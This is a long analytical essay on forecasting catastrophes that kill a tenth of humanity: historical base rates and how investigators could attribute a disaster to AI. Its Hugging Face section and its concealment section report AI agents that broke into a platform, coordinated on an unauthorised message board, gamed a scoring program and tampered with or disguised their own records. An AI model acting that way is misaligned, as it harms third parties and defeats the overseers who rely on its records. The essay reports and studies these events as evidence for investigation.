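Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history meets the XPT's definition of catastrophe. It says the Black Death killed about 20% of humanity, but over a few decades. Plague did recur for decades, but the first wave crossed Europe in about seven years and killed most of its victims in four or five. If that wave killed 20% of humanity, it would almost certainly qualify, so the main uncertainty is the size of its toll.

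### The Justinianic plague

The sixth-century Justinianic plague was the first known pandemic of *Yersinia pestis*, and estimates of its toll vary widely. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (White and Mordechai, 2020) describes a "maximalist" view that it killed a quarter to half of the Eastern Roman Empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people, within a few years. The world had about 200 million people at the time, so that range is 7.5% to 50% of humanity.

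The top of that range is very hard to defend. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an estimate that the first wave, from 541 to 544, killed 20% of the empire, or about 5.6 million people, which implies a population of 28 million. Even if half had died, the toll would have been 14 million, so a toll of 100 million would require enormous losses outside the empire, for which there is little evidence.

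The estimate of 5.6 million is extrapolated from Constantinople, the best-documented city. John of Ephesus, an eyewitness, put the city's dead at 300,000 and wrote that officials stopped counting at 230,000. Another eyewitness, Prokopios, reported that deaths reached 5,000 a day and then more than 10,000. A city of 500,000 would have been empty after 50 days at the higher rate, so he can't have meant it as an average.

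White and Mordechai simulated the outbreak in Constantinople with several models of how plague spreads. With the values they considered most likely, bubonic plague killed more than half the city, but in less than the four months Prokopios described. Pneumonic plague, which spreads from person to person through the air, killed few on its own. The results depended heavily on the assumptions, so cities with different numbers of rats and fleas could have had very different death tolls. This makes it risky to apply Constantinople's death rate to a whole empire.

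Lee Mordechai and colleagues go further in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?* (2019). They argue that the high tolls rest on a small number of texts, and that papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen do not support a population collapse. In *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021), Sarris accuses some historians of a concerted effort to play down the plague. He predicts in a University of Cambridge article that genetic evidence will change the debate in ways nobody can yet foresee. Geneticists have found the bacterium in an early medieval cemetery in England, where no surviving text records the first outbreak. This shows that the disease travelled further than the chroniclers knew, but not how many people it killed.

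One per cent of humanity was then about 2 million people, or 7% of the empire's population. The death toll would exceed that under even a modest version of the traditional account, but might not under the sceptics' version. To reach 10%, the first wave would have had to kill 20 million people. That is more than two-thirds of the empire's population, although deaths beyond its borders would also count.

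### The Mongol conquests and the Americas after 1492

The Mongol conquests and the collapse of Native American populations may each have killed about a tenth of humanity, but over much longer periods. Estimates of deaths from the Mongol conquests commonly range from 20 to 60 million between about 1206 and 1279, when the world had roughly 400 million people.

The evidence for these figures is poor. The Persian historian Juvayni reported 1.3 million dead at Merv, more people than the city could plausibly have held. In northern China, registers show about 8.4 million households in 1207 and fewer than 2 million in the 1230s, but many of the missing families had fled or come under the control of lords who kept them off the lists.

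If a quarter of the deaths in the Mongol conquests fell in the worst five years, 1.3% to 3.8% of humanity was killed in that period. To reach 10%, two-thirds of the deaths would have had to fall within five years even under the 60-million estimate, or half under Astral Codex Ten's figure of 20% of humanity, although armies campaigned in different regions for seventy years.

In 2019, Alexander Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. The middle half of their estimates ran from 45 to 78 million. By 1600 the population had fallen by about 90%, which implies some 55 million deaths from epidemics, war, enslavement and famine, or 11% of a world population of about 500 million. Nobody had taken a census of the two continents before the Europeans arrived, so researchers estimate the 1492 population from later Spanish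 counts and tribute lists, or from the number of people the land could feed. Earlier scholars' estimates ranged from 8 million to more than 100 million.

Spread evenly over the period, 55 million deaths come to about 0.5% of humanity every five years. But the deaths were uneven, and an epidemic in Mexico from 1545 to 1548 may have killed 5 to 15 million people, or 1% to 3% of humanity. Although the population of two continents fell by nine-tenths, a question with a five-year window would probably have resolved "yes" at a 1% threshold and certainly "no" at 10%.

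### Verdicts at 1% and 10%

Each verdict in the table covers the crisis's worst five years. Except for the Justinianic plague, the ranges combine published estimates with the assumptions above, so they show the extent of disagreement and aren't confidence intervals.

| Crisis | Estimated deaths | World population | Share of humanity, whole crisis | Share, worst five years | At least 1%? | At least 10%? |
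|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justinianic plague, first wave | No agreed minimum; 15–100 million on the maximalist view | 200 million | Up to 50% | Up to 50% | Disputed | Only on high estimates |
| Mongol conquests | 20–60 million | 400 million | 5–15% | 1.3–3.8% | Probably | No |
| Black Death | 24–58 million | 360–443 million | 5.4–16% | 4.9–14.5% | Yes | Disputed |
| Americas, 1492–1600 | 55 million | 500 million | 11% | 1–3% | Probably | No |
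| 1918 influenza | 17–100 million | 1.9 billion | 0.9–5.3% | 0.9–5.3% | Probably | No |
| Second World War | 60–85 million | 2.3 billion | 2.6–3.7% | 2.3–3.3% | Yes | No |
| Chinese famine | 15–45 million | 3.0 billion | 0.5–1.5% | 0.5–1.5% | Too close to call | No |

No past crisis clearly killed 10% of humanity within five years. The Black Death may have, and the Justinianic plague did only if the higher estimates of its death toll are right.

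The Chinese famine is the most recent crisis in the table, but whether it met the 1% threshold is less certain than whether the Black Death did. A toll far from the threshold can be uncertain by a factor of three without changing the result, but a much smaller error can change it when the toll is close to the threshold.

### Base rates by threshold

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, and forecasters often start from one before they consider what has changed. Dividing the number of events by the number of years works well for common events, but it gives zero for anything that hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If an event has happened in s of the past n years, the rule puts the chance for next year at

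(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. For longer periods, a closely related formula treats the yearly rate as unknown and initially gives every possible rate equal weight. The chance of at least one event in the next m years is then

1 − [n / (n + m)]^(s + 1).

Samotsvety counts four pandemics in the past hundred years that meet a low threshold, about 0.01% of humanity dying in a single year: the influenzas of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. With four events in 100 years (s = 4, n = 100), the chance of at least one more in the next century is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%.

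One of Samotsvety's forecasters counted two qualifying wars in the past century, the world wars, which gives an 88% chance per century. But the First World War ended more than a hundred years before the 2024 forecast. The group left out the 1918 influenza for that reason, and leaving out the First World War too reduces the count to one and the chance to 75%. Another forecaster used data from 1400 to 2000 and got 21.5% per decade, or 91% per century.

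None of those four pandemics comes close to the 1% threshold. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed about 0.19% of humanity in 2020 and 2021. The next table extends the calculation to higher thresholds. The 1% calculation covers 1901 to 2025 and allows for doubt about the 1918 influenza and the First World War, whose toll was also close to 1%. The 10% calculation covers 541 to 2025 and allows for doubt about both plagues.

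| Threshold | Pandemics in the record | Chance of one in the next century | Wars in the record | Chance of one in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.01% in one year | 4 in 100 years | 97% | 1 or 2 in 100 years | 75% or 88% |
| 1% in five years | 0 or 1 in 125 years | 44% or 69% | 1 or 2 in 125 years | 69% or 83% |
| 10% in five years | 0, 1 or 2 in 1,485 years | 6%, 12% or 18% | 0 in 1,485 years | 6% |

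Raising the threshold from 0.01% to 1% lowers the chance of a pandemic that meets it by less than a factor of three, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 1% to 10% lowers the chance by roughly a factor of four to seven if doubts about each plague or pandemic are resolved the same way in both rows.

At the 10% threshold, the chance per century is 6% if neither plague qualifies. Counting the Black Death doubles the 6%, and counting both plagues triples it. Arguments about fourteenth-century Egypt and China therefore affect a forecaster's starting point for this century.

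The choice of record matters just as much. Four pandemics in the verdict table may have reached 1% since 541: the two plagues, the Mexican epidemic of the 1540s and the 1918 influenza. Counting all four over the longer record gives a 28% chance per century instead of 44% or 69%. That is close to the 25% per century that Astral Codex Ten quotes and to the figures the XPT's teams used. The longer record includes more events but probably still misses some, because nobody compiled global statistics in early centuries such as the ninth.

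Forecasters using the same rule can treat the historical record differently. Samotsvety estimated a 1.2% yearly chance (2/167) of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859, counting that storm as an event. It estimated a 0.5% yearly chance (1/209) of an eruption like Tambora's in 1815, but counted only the years since that eruption. Leaving out the 1859 storm in the same way would have halved the solar storm estimate.

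The XPT superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Over a similar period, Laplace's rule gives about 5% if no past event reached the 10% threshold, 10% if one did and 14% if two did. The superforecasters' total is therefore in line with history, but most of it came from nuclear weapons and AI, which have never come close to the threshold. They gave only a 1% chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, the only danger that may plausibly have reached it before.

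### Objections to using the past

#### Small samples

One or two events in fifteen centuries are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the Black Death is the only event, a 90% interval for the chance of another within a century runs from about 2% to 27%, and that ignores any doubt about the historical record. When there are no events, as for wars at the 10% threshold, the result depends almost entirely on the length of the record and the starting assumption. The table's 6% for wars would be the same for meteorites or any other danger that had never killed a tenth of humanity, so it is better read as a sign of how little we know than as a forecast.

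Extending a power law from smaller disasters to larger ones uses more of the record, but it requires an assumption about the largest disasters, for which there are hardly any data. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that such calculations can differ widely. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

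The choice of cases is also a problem. The seven crises in the table are famous partly because they were so large, and others may meet the 1% threshold. For example, the droughts and famines that struck China, India and Brazil between 1876 and 1879 may together have killed more than 1% of humanity, but a judge would have to decide whether they were one event or several. Starting the record in 541 raises the estimate, because one of the candidates began that year. If only the Black Death is counted, starting in year 1 instead lowers the chance per century from 12% to 9%.

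#### Survivorship

Some disasters cannot appear in the historical record because, if they had happened, nobody would be here to look for them. Beard and colleagues call this the anthropic shadow. It makes the absence of past extinctions weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The objection has much less force at a threshold of 10%, because nine people in ten would survive and many of their descendants would be alive today. A milder version still applies. Societies that collapsed completely left fewer documents than those that recovered, so the worst regional disasters may be the least known. Beard and colleagues also describe Gordon Woo's proposal to include near misses, which would add information about wars that almost happened. The forecaster would then have to judge how close each war came to starting and how many people it would have killed.

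#### A changed world

Medieval Europe had no antibiotics, vaccines or germ theory, and its towns couldn't import food from other continents. Modern medicine can usually cure plague if treatment starts early. But aircraft can carry a new pathogen around the world within days, and a few countries have weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. The world's population has also grown, so the 50 million deaths that might have been over 10% of humanity in 1350 would be 0.6% now.

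Forecasters can adjust for such changes, though largely by judgement. Samotsvety's forecasters started from a pandemic base rate of 34% per decade and reached a combined forecast of 22%, about a third lower. They cited better treatments as a reason to go lower, and lockdown fatigue, global travel and bird flu as reasons to go higher. The XPT superforecasters made a much larger reduction for natural pathogens at the 10% threshold. If the Black Death qualifies, their forecast is roughly a tenth of the historical rate. That implies modern medicine and public health have made plagues of that size about ten times rarer, which a single century of good records can't confirm.

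#### No precedent for AI

AI has never caused a disaster on any of these scales, and Laplace's rule gives absurd results for a danger with such a short history. If the record starts in 1956, when researchers adopted the term "artificial intelligence", seventy years without a catastrophe imply a 51% chance of one by 2100. If it starts with the rise of deep learning in 2012, the chance is 84%. Both figures come from the rule's starting assumption and not from any information about AI. The rule assumes that a very high yearly chance of catastrophe is as likely as a very low one, and a short record does little to correct this.

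Forecasters can break an unprecedented disaster into steps that have precedents. Beard and colleagues describe estimates of nuclear war that multiply the chance of a crisis by the chances of each later stage of escalation. For an AI-assisted pandemic, a forecaster could use the record of laboratory accidents, attempted biological attacks and natural epidemics. This works less well for a scenario in which an AI system acts against people's wishes on a global scale, because the most important steps have no precedents either.

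History also gives a sense of scale for forecasts that rest on other arguments. Since 541, only the Black Death has killed at least a tenth of humanity, and one such event in 1,485 years is a rate of 0.067% a year from all causes. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a similar rate for AI alone, and AIRO's models imply a rate more than four times as high between 2031 and 2050. A forecaster could have good reasons for either rate, but they would have to be based on what AI can do, because the past contains nothing like it.

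## What investigations can establish about AI's part in a disaster

An attribution rule is only useful if someone can find the facts it depends on. To decide whether a false AI warning started a war, a judge would need to know what the system reported, who read the report and what they would have done without it. Even for COVID-19, the deadliest disaster of this century, investigators have not established how the pandemic began.

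### The origin of COVID-19

Scientists sequenced the COVID-19 virus within weeks of the first reported cases, but almost seven years later they still don't agree on how it first infected people. It may have come from an animal, perhaps one sold at a market in Wuhan, or escaped from a laboratory in the same city.

In March 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international experts called a laboratory escape "extremely unlikely" as the source of COVID-19 (Kramer, 2021, *Here's what the WHO report found on the origins of COVID-19*). Science News' *4 takeaways from the WHO's report on the origins of the coronavirus* mentions reports that the Chinese government had controlled which sites the team visited and influenced the wording of its findings. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough.

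Tedros then set up an advisory group, now made up of 27 experts, which published its conclusions in June 2025. The group thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. According to WHO (2025), China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. One member of the group resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

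American intelligence agencies disagree too. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural infection from an animal, all with low confidence. The Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory accident, and the CIA joined them in January 2025, with low confidence. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) goes further than the agencies and presents a leak as the virus's true origin. Tulsi Gabbard, who became director of national intelligence in 2025, has also disputed how the agencies reached their views. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reports her accusation against Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser during the pandemic.

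A judge who relied on the WHO report in 2021 would have almost ruled out a laboratory accident, while one who relied on the White House in 2025 would have concluded that one had happened. The records from Wuhan were missing in both years.

An AI-designed pathogen would be even harder to investigate. After tracing the pathogen to a laboratory, investigators would have to find out whether someone there had used an AI model and whether that person could have made the pathogen without it.

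### How climate scientists attribute disasters

Climate scientists don't usually try to prove that greenhouse gases caused a particular heatwave. They estimate how much more likely the gases made it, in four steps:

1. Define the event by a measurement, such as an average temperature above a certain level across a region for three days.
2. Use weather records to estimate how often such an event happens in today's climate.
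3. Run climate models many times with today's greenhouse gases and many times with pre-industrial levels, leaving out models that reproduce past weather badly.
4. Compare the event's probability in the two sets of runs.

If an event has probability P₁ with the extra greenhouse gases and P₀ without them, the gases made it P₁/P₀ times as likely. As in epidemiology, the attributable fraction is 1 − P₀/P₁.

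Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen published the first well-known study of this kind in 2004. They found that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as that of 2003, which makes the attributable fraction at least 50%. In 2021 the research collaboration World Weather Attribution estimated that a heatwave in western North America would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, which puts the attributable fraction above 99%.

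Researchers can extend the method to deaths. Daniel Mitchell and colleagues (2016) estimated that the 2003 heatwave killed about 735 people in central Paris and 315 in London. They attributed 506 of the Paris deaths and 64 of the London deaths to human-caused climate change.

An investigation's result depends on the question researchers ask. After Russia's severe 2010 heatwave, one team concluded that natural variability explained most of its intensity, while another estimated an 80% chance that Moscow's July temperature record would not have happened without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed in 2012 that the two findings were compatible. Natural weather patterns accounted for most of the heat, but warming had made a heatwave that severe about three times as likely. Similarly, an AI system might greatly raise the chance of a war but have little effect on how many people died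 once it began.

This method would be much harder to apply to an AI catastrophe. Climate models are based on known physics, and scientists can check them against decades of weather records. Nobody has a comparable model of how governments would behave in a world without AI.

Investigators could still rerun part of what happened. After a war that followed a false AI warning, engineers could feed the recorded sensor data to the AI system 1,000 times with small variations, and do the same with the older system it replaced. If the AI system raised a false alarm in 300 runs and the older one in 3, switching to AI would have made a false alarm 100 times as likely under those conditions. The experiment couldn't show whether the commanders would have launched their missiles without the false alarm. It would also require the original data and a working copy of the AI system.

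### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators can learn a lot about what an AI system did if its records survive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

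METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an automated program would score them on a test.

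The researchers also checked how complete the transcripts were by choosing 100 messages at random and searching for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

More data changed the researchers' understanding of events. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts and provided nearly 1,200 more only on the third visit. Until then, the researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of a project. It was actually part of an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as originally planned, the researchers would have misunderstood one of the main participants.

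The causes of the agents' behaviour were harder to establish. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the permitted way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the researchers couldn't rerun the main model with solvable tasks or different instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Their agreement with the company also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether better safeguards would have stopped it.

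OpenAI had a stake in the findings. It agreed on the questions with the researchers, set the range of dates, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers also acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a worry that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

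Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's report puts the peak of the attack between July 11 and 13. This fits METR's timeline, but both accounts depend on OpenAI's records. Hugging Face provides better confirmation, because it separately reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13.

### The Binance theft and the November outages

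On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, reports no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but argues that its speed suggests the hackers had help from AI. The hackers had destroyed some of the logs that could have helped investigators.

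Speed is weak evidence of AI use without an estimate of how fast skilled people could have worked. Binance traced the operation back to June, so the hackers had months to prepare. North Korean hackers had also stolen about $600 million from another cryptocurrency network in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Others thought AI had played a different part. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was that the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools, and that no other step required AI. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames the hack on employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking.

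These explanations could all be partly true, but each would need different evidence. Proof that the hackers used AI might exist only on their own computers. To assess the role of Binance's AI tool, investigators would need the company's records and some way to judge whether the hackers could have succeeded without the tool.

The loss was above $1 billion even after other companies froze about $2.5 billion of the stolen money. Someone judging Manifold's question about an AI incident of that size would therefore have to decide whether AI was more than a tool, and on Segal's account it probably wasn't.

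Many people who commented on AI's role had something to gain or knew little about what had happened. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls, and the hackers had used fake job interviews. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier, a claim that draws attention away from Binance's security. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this general remark as blaming AI for the theft. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) published one expert's warning the day after the theft, four days before Binance released its first detailed account.

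People also suspected AI in November, when technology failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the American air traffic system within a week. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) was already discussing AI as an explanation on November 18. The US government said there was no sign that the failures were connected or caused by attackers, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI had not caused it.

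AI may still have been a but-for cause of the NSA's outage. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations rushed to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after this work. Without AI, the flaws might have remained unknown, and the outage might not have happened that day. But criminals might instead have found the flaws first and done more damage.

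The official denials mostly concerned cyberattacks and links between the outages, so they didn't settle whether AI had contributed indirectly. Most of the organisations were explaining their own failures, and outsiders couldn't check their records. The timing of the outages is poor evidence of a common cause without an estimate of how often several large systems fail in the same week by chance.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

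Chatbot conversations are often preserved in full, but courts still have to decide what the user would have done without them. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death in 2025, and both sides relied on his conversations with ChatGPT. His parents argued that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and isolated him from his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The conversations record what he read, but they can't show whether he would have lived if he had never used a chatbot.

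The effect of medical advice may be easier to establish, because doctors know much more about the danger of stopping a seizure medicine than about how a conversation affects a person's risk of suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures. The court would still need to know whether she followed the schedule and whether she would have reduced the medicine without it.

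A court can also reject a claim without deciding whether AI contributed to a death. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts that argument, it may never need to decide whether ChatGPT influenced him. A settlement would also leave this undecided. A forecasting question that treats "not liable" as "not caused by AI" could resolve incorrectly.

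Comparing large groups could reveal an effect that can't be seen in any single case. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a billion people used chatbots and had the same suicide rate, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, about 900 more would die each year, but the conversations wouldn't reveal which deaths those were. Chatbots might also prevent some suicides. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need a similar group of people who didn't use chatbots, and the two groups might differ in many other ways.

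### What would remain after the loss of a tenth of humanity

The evidence available in these cases varies widely:

| Case | Records | Access to the suspected cause | Comparison without it | Independence of investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Important early data missing | Limited access to laboratories | Not possible before the source is known | Governments controlled much of the evidence |
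| Heatwaves | Decades of measurements | Scientists can simulate the climate | Model runs without added greenhouse gases | Usually high |
| Hugging Face | Nearly complete for the main events | Main model unavailable | None for the main model | Outside researchers on OpenAI's terms |
| Binance | Some logs destroyed | Hackers' computers out of reach | None | Police, but also a company with a stake |
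| November outages | Held by the affected organisations | Controlled by those organisations | None published | Mostly low |
| Chatbot deaths | Often complete conversations | Controlled by the developer | Possible for groups, not individuals | Courts, using evidence from both sides |

Good records let investigators establish what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not why. To say how much difference AI made, investigators also need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Climate scientists can quantify the effect of greenhouse gases because they can make that comparison, which the people arguing about Binance can't do for AI.

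Whether records survive a catastrophe would depend heavily on its type. A pandemic might leave data centres intact but kill many of the people who know how to use them. A nuclear war could both destroy the warning system's logs and kill the commanders who read its messages. A cyberattack might erase the logs early on.

Records can also disappear before anyone knows they matter. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk AI systems and doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. If a catastrophe unfolded over several years, companies could legally delete logs from its early stages before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

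Copies of an AI model might survive in several places, but investigators would need the exact version involved, the software it ran with and enough computing power. METR's analysis required a system that could process up to 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, a minute. Such a system might be impossible to arrange during long power cuts.

The hardest problem would be the lack of a comparison, because researchers would have only one catastrophe to study. They could compare AI-assisted laboratories with others, or replay a warning system's data, to estimate how much AI had raised the chance of one step. But they might still not know its effect on all the later steps.

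Independent investigators would also be scarce, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would affect almost every country. Governments at war with one another would probably reject findings that blamed them. But the scale of the harm would give survivors a much stronger reason to demand access to evidence than anyone had after the Binance theft, which would help investigators.

### If the AI system or its owner hides its role

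The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already tried to tamper with their own records. At least 20% of those in METR's transcripts showed interest in doing so, and about 7% had disguised some of their actions. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scoring program, not human investigators. OpenAI said that agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by July 19. OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages before then, but couldn't rule it out.

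METR also argued that if agents had managed to erase major evidence, it would probably have seen intermediate-sized attempts that were less successful. This argument is reasonable when more than a thousand agents are experimenting at once, but it would be much weaker for a single, more capable AI system that successfully tampered with its records on the first attempt.

The researchers had so much text that they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved. In one case, the model described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had deliberately lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. After a catastrophe, investigators might have to rely even more on AI analysts, including copies of the system under suspicion.

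An AI system's owners can hide evidence by refusing access, choosing which records to hand over or deleting the rest. Armed forces could keep the details of a warning system secret for years. People might also exaggerate AI's role. For example, a commander who had launched missiles deliberately might forge or delete records to blame software.

The possibility of concealment weakens any finding that AI was not involved. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that AI caused a disaster. If they would find evidence 90% of the time when AI was the cause, and never when it wasn't, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 9%. If concealment reduces that 90% to 20%, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance only to about 44%.

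Concealment is harder when several organisations hold records, because an AI system or company that altered its own logs would also have to alter matching ones held by cloud providers, customers and victims. Hugging Face's separate account of when the attack ended is a small example. After a global catastrophe, such records would be most useful if someone had stored copies in countries that had escaped most of the damage.

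## How often a question would be settled wrongly

Even with good evidence, someone has to decide whether the facts meet a question's written criteria. That decision can be wrong because researchers misjudged the death toll or the cause, or because the wording didn't fit what happened.

### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, they normally reject any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but make exceptions for important ones. That limit suits ordinary questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert took an average of 13 minutes each to resolve 100 questions by hand. Deciding whether AI had killed 830 million people would take much longer, given that three researchers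 spent six days at OpenAI investigating one break-in.

Metaculus can assign its most important questions to a Resolution Council, one or more named people with authority to decide how a question resolves. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement. The XPT's organisers promised a panel of experts if reasonable people disagreed about whether a nuclear catastrophe had happened. On Manifold, the person who created a market usually decides how it resolves.

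Other questions depend on a named source, which can be a single person. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The answer will be easy to check, but it depends on Bostrom's opinion and his willingness to state it.

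Metaculus can close a question without deciding the answer. It uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. For example, if a war followed a false AI warning and records of the warning were missing, the question would probably be resolved as "Ambiguous". If everyone accepted the facts but the criteria didn't cover a disaster with two causes, it would be "Annulled".

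Metaculus also warns that a heavy burden of proof biases a question towards "no". A question about deaths caused by AI has this problem, because a judge who finds the evidence inconclusive may rule that AI did not cause them. A careful question would specify whether such a case resolves "no" or goes unscored.

The date on which a question is resolved can also change the answer. WHO first put excess deaths in 2020 at about 4.5 million and later lowered the figure to about 3.5 million. A question with a threshold of 4 million would have resolved "yes" on the first estimate and "no" on the second. Metaculus can correct a resolution it later finds was wrong, but this may be awkward for a platform that has already paid out prizes.

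### Disputes over ordinary questions

A question's wording can make it hard to resolve even without a catastrophe. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026. The question's author didn't know that Facebook had already introduced one, so the question resolved as ambiguous.

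Looser questions are quicker to write but easier to dispute. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thought the average Manifold market far too vague, but noted that Metaculus resolutions quite often depend on what most people consider a technicality. Traders may have a financial reason not to ask for clarification. In the discussion under *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader pointed out that if a creator publicly confirms a trader's reading of the rules, other people can profit from the answer first.

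Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions end without a verdict. They also built a system in which AI agents write and resolve questions. When an expert checked 100 of its resolutions, two had the wrong answer and two should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). All three questions that needed annulment lacked the expected data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection.

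These rates would probably be at least as high for catastrophe questions. Most of the system's questions were about topics such as regulations, markets and court cases, and resolved within three months. A shutdown interrupted one data source, but a catastrophe could interrupt most of them at once.

### The near miss in LEAP

LEAP's question about restrictions on AI releases nearly resolved "yes" in June 2026, when a US order cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The only reason the order didn't count was that both models had already been released. It would probably have counted if it had come before the release, or if the question had asked about restricting access.

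The median expert had given a 25% chance of a qualifying restriction by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Some who expected one early had argued that AI was already dangerous enough to prompt action. The June order supports their argument, though their forecasts get no credit for it. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some who expected a later date thought governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. The order fits that argument, so the "no" depends on a distinction that forecasters had already considered.

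### Errors in the death toll

Suppose a disaster kills 11% of humanity, and the estimated death toll has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of a tenth of its value, or 1.1 percentage points. The estimate will fall below the 10% threshold if it is too low by more than 1 percentage point, or 0.91 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 18% of the time.

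For a true toll of T per cent and a standard error equal to a fraction s of the toll, the chance of a wrong "no" is

Φ[−(1 − 10/T) / s],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this chance for several tolls.

| True toll, share of humanity | Standard error 10% of the toll | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 18% | 32% | 41% |
| 12% | 5% | 20% | 34% |
| 15% | 0.04% | 5% | 20% |
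| 20% | Under 0.001% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 30% | Under 0.001% | 0.04% | 5% |

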